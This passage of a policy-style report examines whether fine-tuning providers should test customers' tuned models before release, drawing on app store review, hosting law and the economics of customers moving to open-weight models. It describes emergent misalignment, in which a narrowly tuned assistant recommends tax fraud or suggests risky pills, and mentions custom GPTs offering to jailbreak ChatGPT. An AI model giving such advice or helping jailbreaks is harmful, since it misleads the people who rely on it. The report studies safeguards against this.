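Apple's public appeal figures cover apps it removed after publication. It received 26,305 such appeals in 2025 and restored 423 apps, or 1.6%. Apple says it had removed most of these apps for illegality or fraud, so the low rate doesn't show that its reviewers seldom make mistakes about honest developers. EU law requires a separate complaints process for businesses. According to Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system*, Apple received complaints from only 48 businesses in the year to July 2025 and took four days on average to deal with them.

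Legal pressure explains much of this openness. Apple agreed to publish review figures when it settled a developers' class action, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data* (2025). MacRumors also notes that some fraudulent apps still get through review.

### Sites for sharing models

Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model for others to download, resembles a fine-tuning provider more closely than an app store does. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) examines how Hugging Face, the code-sharing site GitHub, and Civitai, a site for image-generating models, handle harmful uploads. These sites rely on licences that forbid certain uses, limits on who can download a model, automated screening, and reports from users. Their staff generally look closely at a model only after it is public and somebody has objected.

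Platforms tightened their rules mainly in response to incidents and press coverage. In 2022 a YouTuber fine-tuned an open-weight model on posts from a notoriously abusive message board and uploaded the result, GPT-4chan, to Hugging Face. Researchers protested, and Hugging Face blocked access to the model. Gorwa and Veale discuss payment companies only as a possible source of pressure.

They describe the problem as unusually hard because a model can both contain harmful content and serve as an open-ended tool. A site could judge a model by what its maker intended, what its maker knew, or what people could do with it. GPT-4chan would fail a test of intent because its maker deliberately trained it on abusive posts. The bookkeeping firm would pass tests of both intent and knowledge. A rule based on possible uses would catch the firm's assistant, but also nearly every other capable model. To deal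 with emergent misalignment, a site would have to test how a model behaves when nobody wants anything harmful from it.

### OpenAI's review of custom GPTs

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT to which a user has added instructions, reference files or connections to other apps, without changing the model's parameters. Users had made more than 3 million of them by the time OpenAI opened its GPT Store in January 2024, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches GPT Store, Review System, Management Tools*. OpenAI announced a review system at the same time, in which people and software check GPTs against its usage policies and brand guidelines, and users can report violations that the review misses.

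*A report exposes policy violations in OpenAI's GPT Store* describes a TechCrunch survey that found numerous GPTs in the store that seemed to break its rules, including some that offered to jailbreak ChatGPT. These should have been easy to catch, because a GPT's name and instructions are ordinary text that a reviewer can read.

When OpenAI restricts a GPT, the user can edit it or appeal. During the appeal, the user can't edit or share the GPT but may still be able to use it privately, according to OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing*. The page is little help after a denied appeal because the text under that heading is a copy of the text for approved appeals. An earlier version included instructions to edit the GPT and try again.

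Appeals can also be slow. In the forum thread *Appeal process for GPT publication now takes painfully long and changed*, one user was still waiting after five months. Another user suspected that the words "Google Ads" in the GPT's name had triggered a filter. OpenAI plans to retire most custom GPTs on 11 December 2026 and move their makers to plugins.

### Cloud hosts and complaints

Companies that rent out servers don't normally inspect a customer's website or program before it goes live. They act when a victim, a copyright owner or a government complains. Staff then decide whether to cut off the service or give the customer time to fix the problem. Google reportedly allows 24 hours. If the complaint was wrong, the customer explains and the host leaves the service running or restores it.

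American courts have so far been reluctant to make hosts search more actively for illegal content. In *Amy v. Apple*, people who appeared in child abuse images sued Apple for not adopting software that could detect known images on its servers. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) reports that in October 2025 the court saw problems with both their argument about Apple's knowledge and their argument for avoiding Section 230 immunity.

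Waiting for complaints would work badly for tuned models. Someone who finds a phishing website can look up which company hosts it, but the bookkeeping firm's client sees only the firm's name on the assistant, so she would complain to the firm, not the fine-tuning provider. She might not complain at all, because she might not recognize confident tax advice as bad until the tax office writes to her.

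### The immunity behind hosting

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from being held liable as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. The protection covers decisions to leave something up or remove it. It has exceptions, such as intellectual property claims, and it doesn't cover content that the service helped create or develop, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

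Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives hosts a weaker, conditional protection. *The hosting defence* (Cowper-Coles and Mountain, 2026) explains that a host isn't liable for unlawful information it stores if it doesn't know about it. For damages claims, the host must also have been unaware of facts that would have made the unlawfulness apparent. Once it knows, it must act quickly to remove the information or block access to it.

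EU law also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what customers store, and a host doesn't lose its protection just because it searches for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. A fine-tuning provider that counted as a host could therefore test its customers' models without losing the protection of Article 6. But if a test showed that a model was producing something unlawful, the provider would have to act.

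The rule about knowledge puts little pressure on providers to find misaligned models, because many of these models' answers are dangerous but not illegal. If a model told a bored user to try some expired pills, for example, a complaint about that answer might not oblige a host to act under Article 6.

In August 2026, a US federal appeals court ruled that Meta couldn't immediately appeal a lower court's refusal to apply Section 230, which makes the law's protection less valuable to companies that have to go to court for it. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, expects services to respond by removing more user posts, since even a case they should win will now be long and expensive. By the same logic, a fine-tuning provider unsure of its immunity might block more models that are harmless.

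Section 230 could also affect whether a state can require fine-tuning providers to test models. In 2025, two courts reached different results on similar questions about Airbnb, in cases Goldman describes. One upheld a New Orleans rule that makes Airbnb verify a rental's registration before taking a booking, because the rule regulates Airbnb as a paid booking agent. The other sided with Airbnb against a Nevada county's rule, because a duty to monitor listings treated the company as their publisher. A law that stopped providers from charging for an untested model might survive under the New Orleans reasoning, but a general duty to monitor customers' models would be more doubtful.

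### Is a company that computes the weights still a host?

A provider would say that it applies the same procedure to every customer's file. The customer chooses the examples, and the provider's machines convert them into new model weights, much as a video site converts an uploaded film into another format. The March 2026 ruling in *Suddeth v. Meta* supports this view. Fraudsters had promoted shares through Facebook adverts, and the plaintiffs objected that Meta's algorithms had spread the adverts. The judge held that Section 230 protected Meta because its tools were neutral and the fraudsters alone had created the content (Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*).

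On the same day, however, the same judge decided a very similar case against Meta. The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* said that the fraudsters had used Meta's generative AI, which added text and images of its own to their adverts. The judge reasoned that Meta had created the added language, even if the fraudsters had inspired it, and refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. (In June he dismissed it anyway, because federal securities law barred the claims.)

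A provider such as OpenAI looks more legally exposed than Meta did. The words that Meta's tool added served the fraudsters' message, but the bookkeeping firm's file contained no message about tax. If the assistant recommends fraud, the advice comes from a model that OpenAI built, trained and ran on its own computers. Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, also thinks a service qualifies for immunity only if it did not contribute to creating the content, according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026). But legal experts told Fortune (2025) that it was unclear whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content, and in some cases unlikely.

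Another case involves EZ Lynk, whose business resembles fine-tuning. It makes a device and app through which drivers install "tunes", software that changes how their vehicles run. Some tunes disable pollution controls. Sidley's *Second Circuit Clarifies Scope of Communications Decency Act Immunity* (2025) reports that EZ Lynk argued it sold only a "pass-through interface" and created no content. The Second Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, let the government's case proceed because EZ Lynk had allegedly contributed "directly and materially" to the illegal tunes, in particular by working with their creators before the system went on sale.

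Goldman objects that every app store helps developers make compatible products, so the ruling could expose all of them to liability. Fine-tuning providers also give customers guides, recommended settings and technical support. But the court inferred that EZ Lynk had deliberately sought out the makers of illegal tunes, whereas a fine-tuning provider doesn't intend a bookkeeping firm's assistant to recommend crimes. The reasoning in *Bouck* poses a greater legal risk to providers when misalignment is accidental, because it didn't depend on Meta wanting the adverts to be false.

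European courts have asked whether a host was neutral or played an active role, as Matheson's *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms* explains. The EU's General Court has held that a platform remains a hosting service even if it checks users' content against its own commercial requirements, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU General Court Issues Judgments on the Digital Services Act*. A release check alone should therefore not cause a host to lose that status. However, an article on Verfassungsblog (2026), a constitutional law site, raises the possibility that companies lose their role as intermediaries when they host what their own AI generates.

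The General Court also said that older rulings on hosts' liability cannot be used to decide what counts as a hosting service under the new Act. A provider might therefore count as a host and have to give customers reasons for a rejection, but still be too active for Article 6 to protect it from liability for the model's answers.

OpenAI seems to be more than a host of the models its customers tune, because it makes the base model, controls the training and generates the answers. Thinking Machines Lab has a better argument that it is only a host, because customers write the training program on its Tinker platform. That argument is stronger still once a customer has downloaded the model and runs it elsewhere. AWS falls somewhere between the two when it tunes an Anthropic model. A provider that loses the protection doesn't automatically have to pay, because the injured person still has to win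 under the ordinary rules on negligence or defective products.

### How a tuned model differs from an app

An app's fault is usually in something its author wrote or chose to include. A reviewer can point to the screen that crashes or the button that hides a charge, and the author can fix it and resubmit. Resubmission would work badly for the bookkeeping firm, because emergent misalignment also depends on the base model and the training method, so correcting the code might not remove it.

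App review also assumes that the developer knows the product better than the reviewer does. A firm that fine-tunes a model does know more about its own function names and database layout, but not about how the tuned model answers questions about health or money, which it had no reason to examine.

A fine-tuning provider can compare every customer's model with the base model it started from, so it can spot a change for the worse without knowing anything about the customer's business. Apple's app reviewers have no original to compare a new app with, though they can compare an update with the previous version.

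The number of models to vet should be manageable. Apple handles about 25,000 app submissions a day. OpenAI's customers trained hundreds of thousands of models in roughly the first seven months of its fine-tuning service, or perhaps one to four thousand a day, and providers can automate most of the questioning.

Apple's rejection rate would be a bad target, however. Apple can reject 23% of submissions because many are unfinished or break a rule. If 0.5% of tuned models were misaligned and a provider blocked 23% of all tuned models, at least 97% of the blocked models would be harmless.

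### Practices worth copying

Apple's division of work between software and people would suit fine-tuning. Software could test every model, and people could read the answers when a model fails or when it will advise the public on a subject like medicine. Relying on software alone could also be legally risky. In *Bouck*, Meta said that software, not a person, had reviewed the adverts, but the judge did not accept this as an excuse for not knowing that they looked fraudulent. Goldman thinks the judge dealt too quickly with the hard question of when a machine's findings count as a company's knowledge. Even so, a provider whose software flagged a model would be unwise to count on the defence that it didn't know because nobody had read the results.

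OpenAI's partial restriction on custom GPTs is also worth adopting. While the bookkeeping firm appealed, its clients would lose access to the assistant, but its own programmers could keep using it if they knew what the test had found. This would be wrong for a model that could spend money or control equipment, since it could do serious damage even in private use.

Knowing who customers are helps less. Apple closed 193,035 developer accounts in 2025, nearly all for fraud, and a fine-tuning provider could similarly exclude people who keep trying to build harmful models. But a clean record is very weak evidence that a customer won't build one by accident. A reputable firm that has trained ten safe models can still upload bad training data for the eleventh. The provider should verify customers mainly so that it knows who will use each model and can reach the right person quickly if it finds a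 fault.

Fine-tuning providers can offer appeals too, although their customers need more help with them. An app developer can defend an app by explaining its code, but the bookkeeping firm can't explain why its assistant recommended fraud, so it would depend on the provider to repeat the test. Apple's four-day average for EU complaints covers only a few dozen cases, but it shows that businesses don't have to wait five months.

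Fine-tuning providers should publish figures like Apple's, but report separately how many models they blocked, how many passed after retraining, and how many they had blocked wrongly. Apple's count of submissions approved after rejection combines those it rejected by mistake with those that developers fixed. Separate figures would give customers better evidence than forum complaints for judging the checks. Apple began publishing its figures because of a lawsuit, so providers may not do this without outside pressure.

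## Whether strict checks push customers to open-weight models

Some customers whose jobs a provider blocks would probably train an open-weight model elsewhere, since good ones are free to download and a small training job can cost less than $20. But nobody has measured how many do. Even if many left, strict checks would increase total harm only if the models they trained elsewhere did more harm than the blocked ones would have. OpenAI's closure of its fine-tuning service is weak evidence either way, because those customers had to leave.

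### The argument in steps

The claim is that strict checks only move risky training to places where nobody inspects it. It rests on four assumptions:

1. Customers still want a tuned model after a provider blocks their job.
2. Open-weight models are good enough to replace closed ones.
3. Training them is cheap.
4. Fewer safeguards apply there.

All four conditions must hold for the same customer. For example, a company that badly wants a tuned model but has nobody who can train one may give up.

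### How many companies want a tuned model

Most companies that build with AI don't fine-tune. In a survey of 1,048 people who build AI products, reported in *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026), most had no fine-tuning. Amplify Partners (2026), the investment firm that ran the survey, says most respondents rewrite the prompt when they want a model to behave differently. In the firm's 2025 survey, 41% of respondents said they fine-tuned, but the questions seem to have differed, so the two results don't show a decline. The sample includes many founders and AI engineers, and the share who fine-tune is probably lower among ordinary companies. The research firm Forrester calls custom models "a relative trickle" across most enterprises, although it names several large companies that have released one, including Thomson Reuters and the insurer Travelers.

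Blocked customers had already decided to fine-tune, so these figures understate how much they want a tuned model. The people who spent weeks resubmitting files to OpenAI clearly wanted one. In the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a customer who uses a tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters says that prompts and retrieved documents can't produce a consistent personality. The bookkeeping firm is a less obvious case because it wants its own function names and database layout, and it could put much of that in a prompt.

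### How good open-weight models are

Open-weight models are good enough for most fine-tuning. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, and by that measure the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap is wider in some fields, such as cyber capabilities, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months.

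The companies that make the best closed models mostly don't let customers tune them, so a customer choosing a model to tune has to leave most of those models out of the comparison.

| Model | Who could fine-tune it | Epoch AI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Customers of OpenAI and Microsoft | 129.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Customers of OpenAI and Microsoft | 137.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Anyone (open-weight) | 140.8 |
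| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 version | Anyone (open-weight) | 145.8 |
| o4-mini | Customers of OpenAI and Microsoft | 146.9 |
| GPT-5 | Customers approved by Microsoft | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Anyone (open-weight) | 151.6 |

Kimi K2.6, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in April 2026, scores well above GPT-4.1. It is about level with GPT-5, given the uncertainty in both scores. A customer who left OpenAI's service for an open-weight model would often have got a better base model. But these scores measure general ability, not how well a model learns a narrow task.

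Customers can use both open-weight and closed models. More than 90% of the open-weight users in Amplify Partners' survey also use closed models, and half of the 1,494 developers SlashData surveyed in May 2026 used both. A customer could therefore keep its account with a strict provider and take only the blocked job elsewhere, perhaps without the provider ever noticing.

### What it costs to train one

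Training Thinking Machines Lab's new model, Inkling 2 Small, on Tinker costs $1.50 per million word fragments, or $3 for the version that handles longer texts, according to 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026). At the lower price, the bookkeeping firm would pay $13.50 to train on its nine million fragments. Larger projects cost more, but not much by business standards. In a demonstration described by 智东西, fine-tuning a small Qwen model to forecast things like the weather cost $426, including failed attempts.

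Using an open-weight model can also be cheaper. Tunguz, an investor, calculated in July 2026 that the median leading open-weight model cost about 15% less to use than GPT-5.2, and the cheapest about 90% less.

The larger expense is skilled staff. Tinker customers write their own training program, and a bookkeeping firm may have nobody who can. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), thinks fine-tuning is losing ground because it is too expensive, risky and slow compared with the alternatives. The need for skilled staff may not last. In the $426 demonstration, Inkling 2 Small did the work itself in just over four hours. It prepared the data, wrote the tests, and abandoned reinforcement learning when that made the forecasts worse. A customer who delegated the work this way would need less expertise, but might never read the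 training examples.

### Whether fewer safeguards apply

A customer who leaves OpenAI or Microsoft will probably meet fewer checks. Thinking Machines Lab describes no data check or release check for Tinker, and a company that trains on rented or owned processors has only the checks it sets up itself. Many practitioners have access to such processors. In a survey by the training community DataTalks.Club, 57% of respondents used cloud processors and 24% had their own, though the question covered running models as well as training them.

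The open-weight base model may also be less safe before fine-tuning. 智东西 reports that Inkling 2 Small scored 14.9 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.8 on Thinking Machines Lab's internal measure of misconduct, such as inventing results or ignoring instructions (lower is better). The previous Inkling-Small scored 75.2, so two open-weight models can differ more from each other than one of them differs from a closed model.

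Leaving OpenAI could even reduce the risk of emergent misalignment, since fine-tuning on insecure code misaligned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more than most open-weight models. The bookkeeping firm might be safer with a typical open-weight model and no checks than with GPT-4.1 and a check that rarely detects the problem. A health company couldn't count on this, because bad medical advice misaligns open-weight models much more reliably than insecure code does.

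### OpenAI's closure

OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it was closing self-serve fine-tuning. The table combines the timetable from OpenAI's current documentation with an earlier version, OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned can't start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a tuned model in the past 60 days can't start new jobs |
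| 23 October 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can't start new jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | Shutdown of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" version of each, along with their tuned versions |

A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 in the first days of January will be able to use the resulting model for little more than a week. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread from May, one developer expected six months' notice before the GPT-4.1 models shut down, but OpenAI gave three months.

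OpenAI told developers in an email that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, so fewer uses need fine-tuning. "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster," it wrote. Sawers quotes the email in an article for Tessl, which sells tools for managing AI agents and so benefits if customers stop fine-tuning. OpenAI's explanation is still plausible, because GPT-5.5 scores 158.2 on Epoch AI's scale, far above any model OpenAI let customers tune. But OpenAI never opened its newest models to self-serve fine-tuning, so demand may have fallen partly because customers could tune only old ones. Developers on OpenAI's forum suspected that it wanted to save money or computing power.

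None of these explanations involves strict checks. OpenAI turned away customers with perfect records along with those whose files it had rejected, and nobody could stay by cleaning up their data. The closure can at most show what customers do when a service disappears. A strict check leaves most customers with a working service and gives blocked customers a reason to fix the problem, so fewer would probably leave.

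### Where the customers went

There seems to be no public count of where OpenAI's customers went. People in the forum threads complain about wasted money, but nobody reports moving to a particular service. Fireworks AI, which hosts open-weight models, immediately tried to recruit OpenAI's customers with a post comparing a closed platform to a landlord who can end the lease. Some customers didn't need an open-weight model, because Google still offered tuning for Gemini and Amazon for one of Anthropic's models. In February, Microsoft planned to keep offering fine-tuning for GPT-4.1 until the base model retires, and to let customers use their tuned versions for another year. OpenAI's customers could perhaps have moved there, though Microsoft had set a March deadline for new customers of at least some of these models.

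Tinker has grown quickly, but the available figures don't establish whether strict checks pushed customers to it. Thinking Machines Lab launched it in October 2025 and opened it to everyone that December, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025). By September 2026 the company's annualized revenue had reportedly passed $100 million, driven mainly by Tinker. The forecasting company FutureSearch puts the likely figure for the autumn at $125 million to $175 million, but it found no credible estimate from before September, so outsiders can't tell whether growth sped up after OpenAI's announcement.

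Tinker's customers also had other reasons to use it. Thinking Machines Lab says the first were AI researchers who didn't want to manage their own processors, and that businesses followed. The move towards open-weight models had also begun before OpenAI's announcement in May 2026. According to LangChain, which makes software for building AI applications, one in three AI teams ran an open-weight model in April 2026, up from one in five nine months earlier.

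### Whether customers will pay for checks

Strict providers would be less likely to lose customers to open-weight models if customers valued safety checks. The closest thing to a test of whether they do is Microsoft's reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, which left preview in May 2026. Microsoft (2026) requires customers to get approval first, and offers guarantees about compliance and service in return. It evidently expects some companies to accept an application process for a model they can't easily tune elsewhere. But its announcement doesn't give a price or the number of customers, and approving a customer is different from testing the customer's model.

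Customers pay more for closed models. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a Mozilla report in which open models account for 20% of usage but only 4% of revenue. By those figures, closed models earn about six times as much per token. Customers probably pay most of that premium for quality, which respondents to Yaron's survey ranked first when choosing a model.

Business customers have pushed Thinking Machines Lab to improve security, but its security features protect customers' secrets and don't protect their clients from dangerous advice. There is no good evidence that customers would pay extra for an emergent misalignment test or that they would leave because of one.

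### Checks on hosted open-weight training

Customers who leave a closed service for an open-weight model may still face checks. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that companies increasingly use these models as managed services. The company running the service can inspect the training data and test the tuned model. Microsoft, for example, could run the same checks on the open-weight models it tunes as on OpenAI's.

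A host can control when customers download the models they train, as Thinking Machines Lab has done with Tinker. When it released Inkling 2 Small in November 2026, customers could train the model immediately but couldn't download their trained checkpoints until the company published the original model's weights. It planned to do that about a week later, after outside safety tests. The company could similarly hold a customer's checkpoint for an hour while it ran a release check.

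Hosts that run strict checks have some protection against losing customers. A company that leaves a hosted service has to find processors and someone to run them, which would cost a bookkeeping firm far more than waiting an hour for a check. Hosts are more likely to lose customers to competing hosts, because switching takes little effort if both offer the same open-weight models. A check would drive away fewer customers if all the large hosts ran it than if only one did.

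Some training will stay beyond the reach of a fine-tuning provider's checks, because anyone can modify an open-weight model at home. Constellation Research reports that developers have uploaded more than 151,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen to Hugging Face, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day in the first seven months of 2026, though many are only compressed copies.

### How many customers would have to leave

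Suppose a provider that has no checks introduces one. Let e be the share of harm that the check prevents among customers who stay, and s the share of customers who leave and train elsewhere without checks. Let k be the harm that a leaver's new model does, compared with the model it would have trained at the original provider. If total harm was 1 before the check, it is now

(1 − s) · (1 − e) + s · k

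This is more than 1 only when k is above 1 and

s > e / (e + k − 1)

If unchecked training elsewhere is no more dangerous than unchecked training was at the provider (k = 1), the check can't increase total harm, even if every customer leaves. For cases where training elsewhere is more dangerous, the table shows the share of customers who would have to leave before the check increased total harm.

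| Harm the check prevents | k = 1 | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Harm never rises | 29% | 17% | 9% |
| 60% | Harm never rises | 55% | 38% | 23% |
| 90% | Harm never rises | 64% | 47% | 31% |

A weak check that annoys many customers is therefore the most likely to be a mistake. The content filters that customers complain about may be an example, at least for emergent misalignment.

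Customers who give up on fine-tuning lower k, because they no longer run the risk of training. If half of those who leave switch to prompting and the other half train models twice as harmful, k averages about 1 and total harm doesn't rise.

If a provider already has a good check, fewer customers can leave before tightening it increases total harm, because those who leave lose the existing protection as well. Suppose the old check prevents 60% of harm, the new one prevents 80%, and unchecked training elsewhere is as dangerous as it would be at the provider. Total harm rises if more than 25% of customers leave. If the new check prevents only 65%, the limit falls to about 8%.

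These limits assume that the customers who leave are typical, but blocked customers are the most likely to leave. The illustrative release check from the cost calculation blocks about 130 models in 10,000, and 30 of them are misaligned. If all 130 customers trained on the same data elsewhere and the same 30 models turned out equally harmful, the check would have prevented no harm, even though only 1.3% of customers had left. It would have increased harm only if the new models were more harmful than the blocked ones. An honest customer might repeat the job unchanged after an unexplained rejection, but is unlikely to do so after seeing its assistant recommend tax fraud.

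### Displacement in other fields

A notorious case of displacement began in August 2010, when the makers of OxyContin, a prescription painkiller, changed the pill to make it harder to abuse. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) found that many users switched to heroin, and that combined deaths didn't fall because each death the new pill prevented was replaced by one from heroin. In the terms of the calculation, enough people switched to a dangerous enough substitute to cancel the benefit. But people with an addiction have a far stronger need for a substitute than a company that wants code in its house style.

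Online communities are a closer comparison, because moving is easy. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2021) studied two Reddit communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit restricted or banned them. Both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but users of one, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation after the move. Strict checks might similarly reduce the number of people training harmful models but leave the most determined working where nobody can see them. This is a serious worry about customers who want a harmful model, but it applies much less to the bookkeeping firm, which never wanted one and would probably welcome the warning.
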